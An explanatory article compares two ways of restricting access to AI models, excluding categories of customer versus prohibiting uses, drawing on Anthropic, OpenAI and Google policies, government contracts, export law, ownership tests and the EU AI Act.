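# Restricting AI access by customer category versus by permitted use

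## What the two kinds of rule restrict and where they apply

AI companies and governments limit access to powerful AI models in two main ways. A customer-category exclusion is a rule under which a provider (the company that develops a model or sells access to it) refuses or limits service because of a customer's nationality, location, owner or sector, regardless of what the customer would do with the model. A use prohibition forbids a purpose or activity, such as mass surveillance or cyberattacks, to every customer it covers.

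One contract can contain both kinds of rule. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, requires customers who sign its *Commercial Terms of Service* to accept a usage policy, the part of a provider's terms that lists forbidden and conditional uses. They must also accept a policy on which countries and regions the company serves.

The wording of a request often does not show whether it is harmful, because many AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both harmless and harmful ends. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone trying to alter a virus to evade the immune system. The two cases differ in who is asking, which a customer-category exclusion addresses, and why, which a use prohibition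 addresses.

### One tool, three customers

Suppose a provider sells a model that compares satellite images of the same place on two dates and marks what has changed. A farm insurer wants to use it to estimate hail damage. The army of the provider's own country and a foreign army each want to use it to find roads cut by floods, so that relief convoys can avoid them, and to choose artillery targets. The provider is considering two rules. One would refuse access to foreign armed forces, and the other would forbid every customer to use the model for targeting.

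| Customer and purpose | Rule: no foreign armies | Rule: no targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Farm insurer, hail damage | Allowed | Allowed |
| Domestic army, flood relief | Allowed | Allowed |
| Domestic army, targeting | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Foreign army, flood relief | Refused | Allowed |
| Foreign army, targeting | Refused | Forbidden |

The two kinds of rule give different outcomes for the domestic army's targeting and the foreign army's flood relief, and the difference is hard to remove by redrafting. If the provider refuses all armed forces, it blocks both the targeting and the flood relief. If it forbids "military purposes" instead, someone has to decide whether an army's flood map serves a military purpose, which is difficult because a map of passable roads is as useful to a tank column as to a relief convoy.

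The provider also needs different information to apply each rule. It must establish who the buyer is to apply the exclusion, ideally before the first image arrives, but it must keep checking what the buyer is doing throughout the service to apply the prohibition. Customers can therefore evade the two rules in different ways. An excluded army can look for a proxy (a person, company or account through which an excluded customer obtains access), perhaps the insurer itself, while one subject only to the prohibition can sign up under its own name and misdescribe the work.

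### Rules that combine customer and use

Many real rules mix the two, for example by banning a use only for some customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, states that its prohibitions "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", but several of them depend on who the customer is. A customer may not identify content to censor on behalf of a government organisation, though ordinary content moderation is allowed. The ban on using Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence applies to everyone, but in practice it affects police forces, prosecutors, courts and their contractors. A police force loses a good part of the product but is not excluded as a customer, since it can still buy Claude for legal research.

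The same policy also allows the reverse, where a use closed to everyone else is open to one government agency. Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that adjust the use limits to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Trusted access is a narrower version of this for private customers, a programme that gives verified customers capabilities blocked for everyone else. Security researchers, for instance, can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards.

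A second mixed form admits a customer only for some uses. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out parts of a contract with the US defence department. The contract's central clause is an any-lawful-use term, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits. The parties added limits on use, including a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of US persons. They also added a limit by customer, under which the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, need a separate agreement to use the service at all.

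Rules also differ in whether they admit everyone except those named (a deny list) or only those named (an allow list). Anthropic uses an allow list alongside general sale. Its *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5.2 as available only to approved partners and Claude Fable 5.2, released the same day, as generally available. Anthropic's regional policy is also an allow list, of countries, and *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended it to exclude firms more than half owned by companies headquartered outside the listed countries.

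The choice of default determines how a rule treats unknown customers. A deny list lets in a new shell company until someone adds its name, while an allow list keeps out an honest new laboratory until someone vets it. The laboratory is then a false positive, a harmless customer or request that a rule wrongly stops. Uses can also go on either kind of list. Most usage policies are deny lists of uses, but a licence to run the satellite tool "for crop insurance only" would be an allow list with one entry.

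### Four routes to the customer, and what the provider sees on each

Either kind of rule is only as effective as someone's ability to notice a breach and act on it, and that ability depends heavily on who runs the model.

When a provider offers a model through its own service, every request passes through systems it controls. It can run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. It can also keep records and close accounts. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. For its most capable models, it keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default and has automated systems review them, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests.

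Even on this route, customers bargain over what the provider may look at. Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let an outside company hold their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme under which customers can keep the stored records in cloud storage they control. It is due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. Automated systems scan the records, warnings go to the customer's own staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to review anything. This suits a bank worried about stolen passwords, but it is a weaker check on a customer that is itself breaking the rules, because the warnings go to that customer.

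Many businesses buy models through a large cloud company. On Amazon Bedrock, the model marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS runs the machines. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic's personnel have no access to the infrastructure that runs Claude there. Anthropic can still set conditions for access. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic requires human review for Claude Fable 5.2, so customers must let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them. AWS does not pass the content on. This arrangement is recent. In June, customers of Claude Fable 5 had to agree to send that data to Anthropic itself, as InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

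AWS says in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it may also ask customers about their use and suspend those who break the terms or do not reply. Anthropic requires first-time customers to submit details of their intended use, though AWS exempts one of Bedrock's two access points. A developer that sold the satellite tool through Bedrock might therefore have the insurer's statement that it assesses hail damage, but only AWS could check the images.

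On a closed or classified government network, a provider's visibility into how its models are used ranges from almost none to, by one company's account, a good deal. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). A provider in that position can still shape what it delivers. In September the court let the Pentagon keep its "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic, and the majority found it reasonable to fear that the company might alter Claude's design to block certain work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

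OpenAI describes a different set-up for its own classified work. It serves the models only from the cloud, never on devices in the field, runs and updates the classifiers itself, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. The company says this will let it verify independently that the department keeps to the limits. This account is OpenAI's own, published within days of signing, and outsiders have little means of checking it. Still, the two cases show that how much a provider sees depends less on secrecy than on who operates the servers and what the contract lets the provider keep running on them.

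Such controls may have limited reach when the customer is a state. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on models in operation. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but none of the twenty was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second rater checked seven of them.

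**Downloaded weights.** An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the provider. Once the files are on the customer's machine, the provider cannot see requests or switch the model off. Ansari adds that a user who retrains the model can remove its built-in safeguards, though if the user runs it on an outside platform, that platform's controls may still apply.

Developers still attach rules to these models. The licences compared in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) all restrict uses. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, includes military use among its restrictions. Breaching the licence for Meta's Llama 4 leads to termination, while Google (for Gemma) and DeepSeek provide for restricting the offender's use. Termination ends the user's legal permission, but the model keeps running, and the developer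 has to learn of the breach from someone else and then sue the user. Excluding customers by category works no better, since anyone who has the files can copy them to an excluded customer.

### Who makes the rules, and what happens to those who break them

**The provider's terms** are the quickest rules to write and change. Anthropic can amend its commercial terms on 30 days' notice. Customers must answer reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. Anthropic can suspend service if it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the usage or regional policy, and it can end the contract if the customer does not fix a material breach within 30 days. If a customer's forbidden use leads a third party to sue Anthropic, the customer must defend the company and cover the damages, and the contract's usual cap on liability does not apply.

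Under a **negotiated contract**, a large buyer can replace some of the standard terms with its own, and neither side can normally change the deal alone. The penalty for a breach is much the same as under standard terms. When asked what would happen if the government violated their agreement, OpenAI said it could terminate the contract, as with any other. Termination might be a serious threat to a small customer, but a defence ministry with other suppliers has less to fear from it.

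**Export law.** The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses both kinds of rule. Its *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* describes end-user controls as restricting exports because of who will receive the item or take part in the deal. End-use controls require a licence because of what someone will do with the item, such as make chemical weapons. Both can apply even if the item and its destination would not otherwise require a licence.

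The best-known deny list is the Entity List, which names people and organisations that the US government reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US security or foreign policy interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can bar offenders from taking part in exports of the items it regulates. Providers pass this legal risk on to their customers through their terms. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid customers to give access to any person or country, or for any use, that US law prohibits.

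**Domestic statute.** A legislature can bind the customer directly, whoever supplies the model. OpenAI's contract refers to several such laws, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the armed forces to enforce the law at home, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes. The Posse Comitatus Act is a mixed rule, since it bars soldiers from work that police officers are allowed to do. An army that used the satellite tool to follow suspects for the police might break it even if the provider's terms did not mention this use. Both statutes carry criminal penalties, which a provider cannot impose and which depend on a prosecutor willing to bring a case against the government's own officials.

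### The four positions

People hold four competing positions on how to use these rules. Some would exclude whole categories of customer. Others would serve nearly everyone and prohibit particular uses. A third group thinks a government should be free to use a model for any lawful purpose, and a fourth would allow sensitive uses only for customers who have proved their identity. They disagree about whether a provider can know who its customers are or what they do, how quickly proxies weaken each rule, whether refusing a sale changes anything when a rival will make it, and who can fairly set the limits.

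## The case for excluding categories of customer

People who favour customer-category exclusions argue that a provider should not rely on some customers' promises about use. A government may force a customer to break its promise, and even if the customer keeps it, the model may strengthen a hostile state or a rival developer. A provider can look up a company's owners but not its intentions. Some institutions also have records that give outsiders little reason to trust them. Anthropic relied mainly on the dangers of state compulsion and help to rivals when it excluded Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. Campaigners against sales to armies and police forces rely more on those institutions' past conduct.

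### Governments that can compel a company

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Anthropic argues that companies subject to such laws may have to share data or help intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer. A manager in Shanghai could accept a usage policy in good faith but be unable to follow it.

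The argument is strongest for harm that happens after the model has answered. Suppose the farm insurer with the satellite tool has a parent company in an excluded country. It asks for maps of hail damage, with no hidden purpose, and the provider's classifiers rightly allow the requests. Six months later, an intelligence agency orders the insurer to hand over its archive, and the maps also show which farm tracks stayed passable after each storm. Even perfect monitoring of requests would miss this, because the transfer happens on the insurer's own computers.

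This argument is weaker if the agency needs the model itself. An insurer ordered to find artillery targets would have to send different images and ask different questions, which the provider might notice. So a promise about use still has some value as long as the provider can see the requests.

Democracies compel companies too. US law lets intelligence agencies order American communications companies to help collect foreigners' messages. Defenders of exclusion answer that a US company can fight such an order before judges the government does not control, as Yahoo did, unsuccessfully, in 2007 and 2008. The Chinese law also requires agencies to respect the rights of organisations, but a company would have to rely on courts under Communist Party leadership to enforce this. The difference is real but one of degree. Anthropic's case also rests on whose side a government is on. Its announcement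 refers to "adversarial nations" and to the strategic interests of the United States and its allies.

### Help from harmless work

A weapons manufacturer could use a general-purpose model only to translate manuals, write payroll software and answer suppliers' emails. None of this would break a ban on weapons work, but it would free staff and money for building missiles. A provider concerned about the manufacturer's overall strength therefore has to refuse it as a customer.

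Anthropic made a version of this argument about commercial companies, whose products could end up serving foreign armed forces. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), the Wall Street Journal had found a wide array of Chinese companies helping the country's army adopt advanced technology, from designing underwater drones to making combat decisions in real time. These findings make the risk plausible for the category but do not show how many of the companies in it do such work.

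The argument has no obvious stopping point. Accounting software and email also free up staff, and few people would refuse to sell those to every company in China. Anyone who treats AI models differently has to argue that they save far more labour than ordinary software and that the customer has no good substitute. But the substitutes were already strong in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* listed Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM among the Chinese alternatives. According to the article, Anthropic's exclusion would have a real effect in China only once US developers could train models on a much larger scale than Chinese hardware allowed.

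The other danger is distillation, in which a developer trains a competing model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic already forbids every customer to use its services to train competing models, but this use prohibition is hard to enforce because a student and a rival laboratory may ask for the same worked solution to the same problem. Excluding the companies most likely to copy the model avoids having to tell the two apart.

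The exclusion has not ended the problem. In June 2026, nine months after it took effect, Anthropic accused entities affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of a massive distillation campaign, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). An exclusion based on country also doesn't cover a rival in California, which is subject only to the use prohibition.

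### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic previously restricted access by location. Its terms for customers on Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI, limited use to supported countries and regions (Anthropic, 2024). A company from an unsupported country could therefore set up a subsidiary in a supported one and sign up from there. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore used to get around controls on US technology.

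On 4 September 2025 Anthropic closed this route by excluding organisations, wherever they operate, whose ownership structures "subject them to control" from places where it does not permit its products. This includes entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. The exclusion took effect immediately and applied to customers on cloud platforms as well as direct customers.

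An unnamed Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban's effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", with no time period given, Semafor reported. The executive acknowledged that some business would probably go to competitors. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest because US providers already faced barriers in the Chinese market. He also called it the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. The expected loss suggests that Anthropic took its security reasons seriously, though keeping a model away from rivals also has commercial value.

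Anthropic's restated rule took effect on 12 November 2026. It now covers organisations in which "people or organizations" in unsupported regions hold a majority stake or control, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The 2025 numerical test applied only to ownership by companies. The rule also excludes employees of a company registered in an unsupported region, even if they work in a supported one, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). A programmer in Belgrade who works for a Moscow company is therefore ineligible.

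Anthropic called the new text a clarification, and Meduza found that the list of countries had not changed since May. Kommersant, a Russian business daily, reported in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) that Anthropic linked the tightening to its planned stock-market listing and the need to stop earning revenue from customers who break its regional policy.

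The rule is broader than the main argument for it. Anthropic's stated concern is with authoritarian governments, but the exclusion applies to owners in any region missing from its list of supported regions. Anthropic leaves regions off that list for legal and regulatory reasons as well as security ones. A company from a country left out only for regulatory reasons would lose access for all its foreign subsidiaries, even if its government could not compel it to do anything.

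### Working out who owns a startup

Defenders of exclusion say that a provider can check who owns a customer through company registers, accounts and shareholder agreements, while no document reliably records what the customer plans to do. This is a fair point about a subsidiary with a single parent, but when ownership runs through a longer chain of companies, the provider first has to decide how to count indirect stakes.

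Suppose a company in an excluded country owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which in turn owns 60% of a startup there. One method multiplies the shares to get 36%, which is below half, so the startup may use the model. The other method traces control link by link. The company controls the holding company, which controls the startup, so the startup is excluded. The table compares the two methods for this case and two others, assuming every owner not mentioned is from a supported country.

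| Ownership of the startup | Multiplying shares | Tracing control | Anthropic's published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| An excluded company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% | 36%: admitted | Control at both links: excluded | Excluded |
| Two excluded companies own 30% and 25% directly | 55%: excluded | Neither controls it alone: admitted | Excluded, on the natural reading |
| One excluded company owns 40% of a holding company, which owns 80%; another owns 20% directly | 52%: excluded | No control through the holding company: admitted | Unclear |

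The published text supports exclusion in the 60% chain. The excluded company can choose the holding company's board, which votes 60% of the startup's shares, so the startup is subject to control from the excluded country. Multiplying the two 60% stakes gives only 36%, but the general clause still applies because Anthropic introduced the numerical test with "includes". The US Treasury also traces majority ownership link by link when it applies financial sanctions, though its threshold is 50% or more.

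The two minority owners together own more than half only if the provider adds their stakes. Anthropic's reference to ownership by "companies" favours adding them, but the plural is not decisive, because the same sentence also uses "entities" for the businesses they own. The reason for the exclusion is a better guide. A government could order two owners from its own country to vote together, but joint control is much less likely if one owner is Chinese and the other Russian. The text makes no exception for that case.

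In the last case, "indirectly" could mean any share held through another company, which gives 52%, or only a share held through a company the owner controls, which gives 20%. Anthropic's 2025 announcement does not define the word, so a startup with this structure would have to ask Anthropic which meaning applies.

The location of a customer's ultimate parent (the company at the top of a chain of ownership) is often a better guide to control than the nationality of the parent's shareholders. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has said that global investors hold about 60% of it, so a test based on investors' nationality might let its foreign subsidiaries in. Anthropic's test is based on where the owning company has its headquarters, which for ByteDance is Beijing, so it excludes ByteDance's majority-owned subsidiaries abroad.

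Ownership can change quickly. A startup that is 45% Chinese-owned becomes ineligible when its Chinese investor buys another 6%, even if its staff and product stay the same. The provider will learn of this only if the startup reports it or someone checks again. Ownership is still usually easier to check than intent, but the provider has to check it repeatedly, using national registers that vary in quality, and some customers hide behind proxies.

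### Location rules at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI publishes a list of countries where its API, the service that connects developers' software to its models, may be used. It warns that using or offering the service anywhere else may lead to a blocked or suspended account. It also blocks customers who pay by methods from unsupported countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Google has also limited its Gemini API to a published list of regions, both for developers and for the people who use their applications.

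These tests depend on location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could pass them, though it would fail Anthropic's ownership test. Location tests are simpler to apply because a provider can compare an internet address and a payment card with a list. But they do little to prevent compelled cooperation, because a parent company can pass an order to a subsidiary in another country. OpenAI's list also doesn't sort countries by how authoritarian they are, since it includes Afghanistan and Azerbaijan.

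OpenAI instead reviews outside services that give users direct access to its models, a policy that applies from 20 November 2026, EconoTimes reported. These services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

### Armies, police forces and immigration agencies

Anthropic does not bar any industry from using Claude. Some people want AI providers to bar certain industries and to refuse armed forces, police or immigration agencies, including those of the provider's own country.

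In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's management had assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. Google decided not to renew the contract. It responded to the employees' wider demand by prohibiting the use of its AI for weapons and some surveillance, while keeping the military as a customer. In February 2025 it dropped both prohibitions. Campaigners can cite this as evidence that limits on use do not last, although Google could have reversed a ban on military customers just as easily.

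In June 2018 Microsoft employees asked their company to cancel its cloud contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports migrants. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, answered that the contract covered email, calendars and document management and had nothing to do with separating families at the border. The employees objected to helping the agency at all, not just to a particular use, so his answer did not address their objection. Others make the same argument against doing even harmless work for foreign armies.

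The clearest exclusion has targeted police forces. In 2019 more than 85 rights groups asked Amazon, Google and Microsoft not to sell face surveillance to governments, citing a history of excessive surveillance of immigrants, protesters and religious and racial minorities. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its face-recognition service, for a year in June 2020 and later extended the suspension. It let organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children keep using the service. The software compared faces in the same way for both groups, but Amazon restricted access by type of customer.

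An institution's record is good evidence about that institution, but weaker evidence about its whole category. The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and many have never misused face recognition. Campaigners reply that police departments share data, so one department's access can become another's. They also argue that police mistakes can do more harm. A mistaken match by a shop may deny someone a refund, while one by the police may put them in a cell, and the police often control the records that would reveal the mistake. These are serious arguments for refusing to sell face recognition to police forces. They are less convincing for a model that a small department would use to translate witness statements, unless one also accepts the argument about harmless work.

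A narrower response is to refuse only the unit with the record. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after journalists reported that military intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its servers. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, so it treated the record as evidence about one unit rather than the whole ministry. Employees who wanted the company to end all its work for the Israeli military thought this was far too little.

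### The harmless majority

The main objection to excluding a category of customer is that most of the people and companies shut out would do no harm. Suppose 1,000 companies belong to an excluded category and ten of them would pass something dangerous to an army. The provider turns away 990 harmless customers to stop ten. If each harmless customer loses one unit of benefit, the exclusion is worthwhile only if each transfer it prevents would do more than 99 units of harm. If five of the ten get in through proxies anyway, the threshold rises to 198. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that ByteDance and Ant Group, two large Chinese companies, evaded restrictions by using overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude.

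Defenders of exclusion have two replies. The first is that the ten can change. If a government can give an order to any of the 1,000 companies tomorrow, their good intentions today offer little protection, which is why Anthropic sets aside the personal preferences of the companies' employees. The second is that the other 990 also do harm if their ordinary work strengthens a hostile state. Both replies are strongest for large technology companies and the most capable models, where a single transfer could matter a great deal. They are weak for a small foreign bakery chain with a Chinese majority owner, which Anthropic excludes on the same terms.

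Enforcement can also block people the rule was not meant to cover. Anthropic's rule depends on location and company ownership and does not ban Russian or Chinese citizens as such. Yet some users reported losing their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). Users with Chinese passports described mixed results in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). One passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November, while others kept their access. These reports come from the users themselves, some of whom may have been in unsupported regions or worked for excluded companies. By 12 November Anthropic had not published the number of identity checks or account closures, so outsiders could not estimate how many closures were mistakes.

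## The case for prohibiting uses instead

Supporters of use prohibitions think a rule should forbid a specific harmful act to everyone, so that harmless customers keep their access. For example, an army could use a satellite tool to pick an artillery target and hit the wrong village, or to map flooded roads for relief convoys, and the harm or benefit would be the same whichever army it was.

Many large customers do some work that a provider would want to support and some that it would not. A defence ministry runs hospitals and pays pensions as well as planning attacks. A provider that must accept or refuse the whole ministry either helps with the attacks or withholds help from the hospitals. A use prohibition lets the provider separate the two, sometimes very finely. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, prohibit a mining company from using the models to infer how its office staff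 feel about their work, but allow it to check whether a worker underground is panicking if safety requires it.

Prohibitions on use also limit friendly customers. Anthropic's ban on surveillance restricts American police forces, which its exclusion of Chinese-owned companies does not. US law enforcement agencies have felt stifled by the surveillance ban, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. This matters most to people who fear misuse by their own government, because a list of foreign adversaries cannot prevent it.

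A customer can also comply with a use prohibition by changing what it does. The bakery chain with a Chinese majority owner would have to change owners to regain access to Claude, however well it behaved. The mining company could drop its emotion-reading feature and keep everything else. OpenAI also lets customers appeal if they think it has enforced its policy wrongly. This gives customers a reason to comply, provided they expect the AI company to notice violations.

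Even when a provider prohibits harmful uses, a hostile government can order a company to hand over the results of permitted work, and permitted work can free up an army's staff and money. Someone who cares most about a hostile state's overall strength will therefore want to exclude customers by category, however well the provider writes its list of forbidden uses.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid

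OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter. The table compares their rules for ordinary customers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones | Bans designing, making or testing weapons, and software for targeting or fire control | Does not mention weapons; bans content that facilitates violence |
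| Surveillance | Bans monitoring or profiling people through their private data without their authorisation, and live biometric identification in public | Bans tracking people without their consent, including by facial recognition | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent |
| Policing | Requires approval for any law enforcement purpose; bans predicting crime solely from traits or profiling | Bans making or suggesting criminal justice decisions, and predictive policing | Does not mention police; requires human supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights |
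| Cyberattacks | Bans breaching others' systems and other malicious cyber activity | Bans finding or exploiting weaknesses without the system owner's authorisation, and making malware | Bans phishing, malware and disruption of others' infrastructure |

Anthropic's weapons clause is the most detailed. A customer that used Claude to choose artillery targets would break it, and probably also the surveillance clause, which forbids "battlefield management". OpenAI's clause is shorter but covers procurement, so a police force could break it by having a model draft a tender for rifles. An arms maker using Google's models would break no express weapons clause, but Google could apply its ban on facilitating violence.

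All three companies' surveillance rules rely heavily on the consent of the person watched. Anthropic's rules also cover the analysis of data already collected, so a customer cannot avoid the ban by giving Claude last year's phone records. Read literally, a consent test rules out much ordinary detective work, since suspects rarely consent to surveillance. Google's one-line ban has no exception for police with a warrant. They would have to rely on the policy's general exception, which lets Google allow a use if substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

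Under Anthropic's policing clause, a detective may ask Claude what the law on burglary is, but not which of three suspects to investigate first. In August 2025 Anthropic simplified this part of its policy because exceptions for back-office and analytical tools had sometimes made it hard to tell what police could do. Anthropic said the rewrite did not change what the policy allowed.

The policies are most alike on cyberattacks. Anthropic requires the system owner's permission, so a security firm hired by a bank may search the bank's network for weaknesses, but a stranger may not.

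### When the answer depends on who is asking

The hired tester and the stranger do identical work and differ only in their relationship to the bank. Anthropic organised its June 2024 policy by "who can use our products and for what purposes". It now says the policy focuses on how people use its products, but a customer's identity still matters, most of all when the customer is a government.

Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024) announced exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law allowed it, for instance to fight human trafficking, uncover secret influence operations or sabotage, or warn of possible military action. Anthropic kept its other restrictions, including those on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations, and limited the exceptions to models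 at AI Safety Level 2, a lower level on its own risk scale.

The current policy is more open-ended. The clause on government contracts names no permitted activity and sets no ceiling on the model's capability.

Whether a request is allowed depends on both the customer and the use. Suppose a selected intelligence agency and a private security firm both ask Claude to trace the members of the same foreign sabotage network. The agency may do so under its contract, while the firm would probably break the ban on tracking people without consent. If the agency then asked for a disinformation campaign, the exceptions announced in 2024 would not cover it.

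Supporters can reply that the same act is less dangerous when the agency does it, because the agency has legal powers and answers to courts and legislators. That is a reasonable ground for treating the agency differently, but people also defend customer-category exclusions this way, by treating the kind of customer as evidence of what it will do.

OpenAI checks the customer more openly. It bars any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use without its approval, and its review considers the partner as well as the proposed use. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced the principles behind these reviews in July. Under them, OpenAI gives priority to partners that share its values and expects to work with the United States and its allies. It also considers democratic governance, human rights and oversight, so an alliance with the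 United States is not enough by itself. A government that passes this check must still follow the limits on use.

### OpenAI's military ban and Google's weapons pledge

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited "military and warfare" as an activity with a high risk of physical harm. This was formally a ban on a use, but it worked much like a ban on a sector, because it would seemingly have stopped a defence ministry from buying the service for any official purpose. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI removed the phrase without announcing it. The new policy barred customers from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

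Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix said the company still forbade any use of its technology to develop or use weapons, "including by the military".

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, said the company had moved from a plain ban towards flexibility and compliance with the law, which permits much military work. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined. She called that separation disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems around it.

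It is unclear how much the old ban achieved. The Intercept found signs that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork, and OpenAI had declined the year before to say whether it would enforce the ban.

OpenAI still forbids ordinary customers to develop or use weapons, but Felix's assurance about the military no longer holds for approved governments. In its 2026 principles, OpenAI does not rule out offensive military operations, and it subjects targeting work to "heightened scrutiny" instead of refusing it. Suchman's worry about support for military operations has largely come true, and the change goes further by extending to targeting itself.

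Google's 2018 pledge prohibited uses from the beginning. Google said it would not design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge governed what Google itself would build, while its Prohibited Use Policy governs its customers. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens of employees had resigned over Project Maven before the pledge.

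In February 2025 Google replaced its list of forbidden applications with broad commitments to innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Google's *Responsible AI* explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. It also argued that democracies should lead in a global competition, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

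The most important change was that Google can now weigh the benefits and risks of a weapons project instead of having to refuse it. Under the 2018 pledge, it could proceed with a generally risky technology if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but it would not build weapons whatever the benefits. It now applies that test to all its work, while promising to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

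Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argued that Google's reversal showed why voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. The organisation did not know how closely Google had followed the old principles, but noted that workers had at least been able to cite them when objecting to a project. Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) called the change a dangerous precedent. Google has not restored the pledge and reported that the revised principles continue to guide its work (Google, 2026).

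### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts use prohibitions into law. Article 5 of the original text bans eight practices:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same likely result
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
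- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce sensitive traits such as their race, religion, politics, union membership or sexuality
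- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

The exceptions to the last ban cover searches for missing people and certain victims, serious and imminent threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes. Police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. The ban applies only to law enforcement, so it also depends partly on who the user is. OpenAI prohibits the same practice for all customers, and several of its other clauses closely resemble Article 5.

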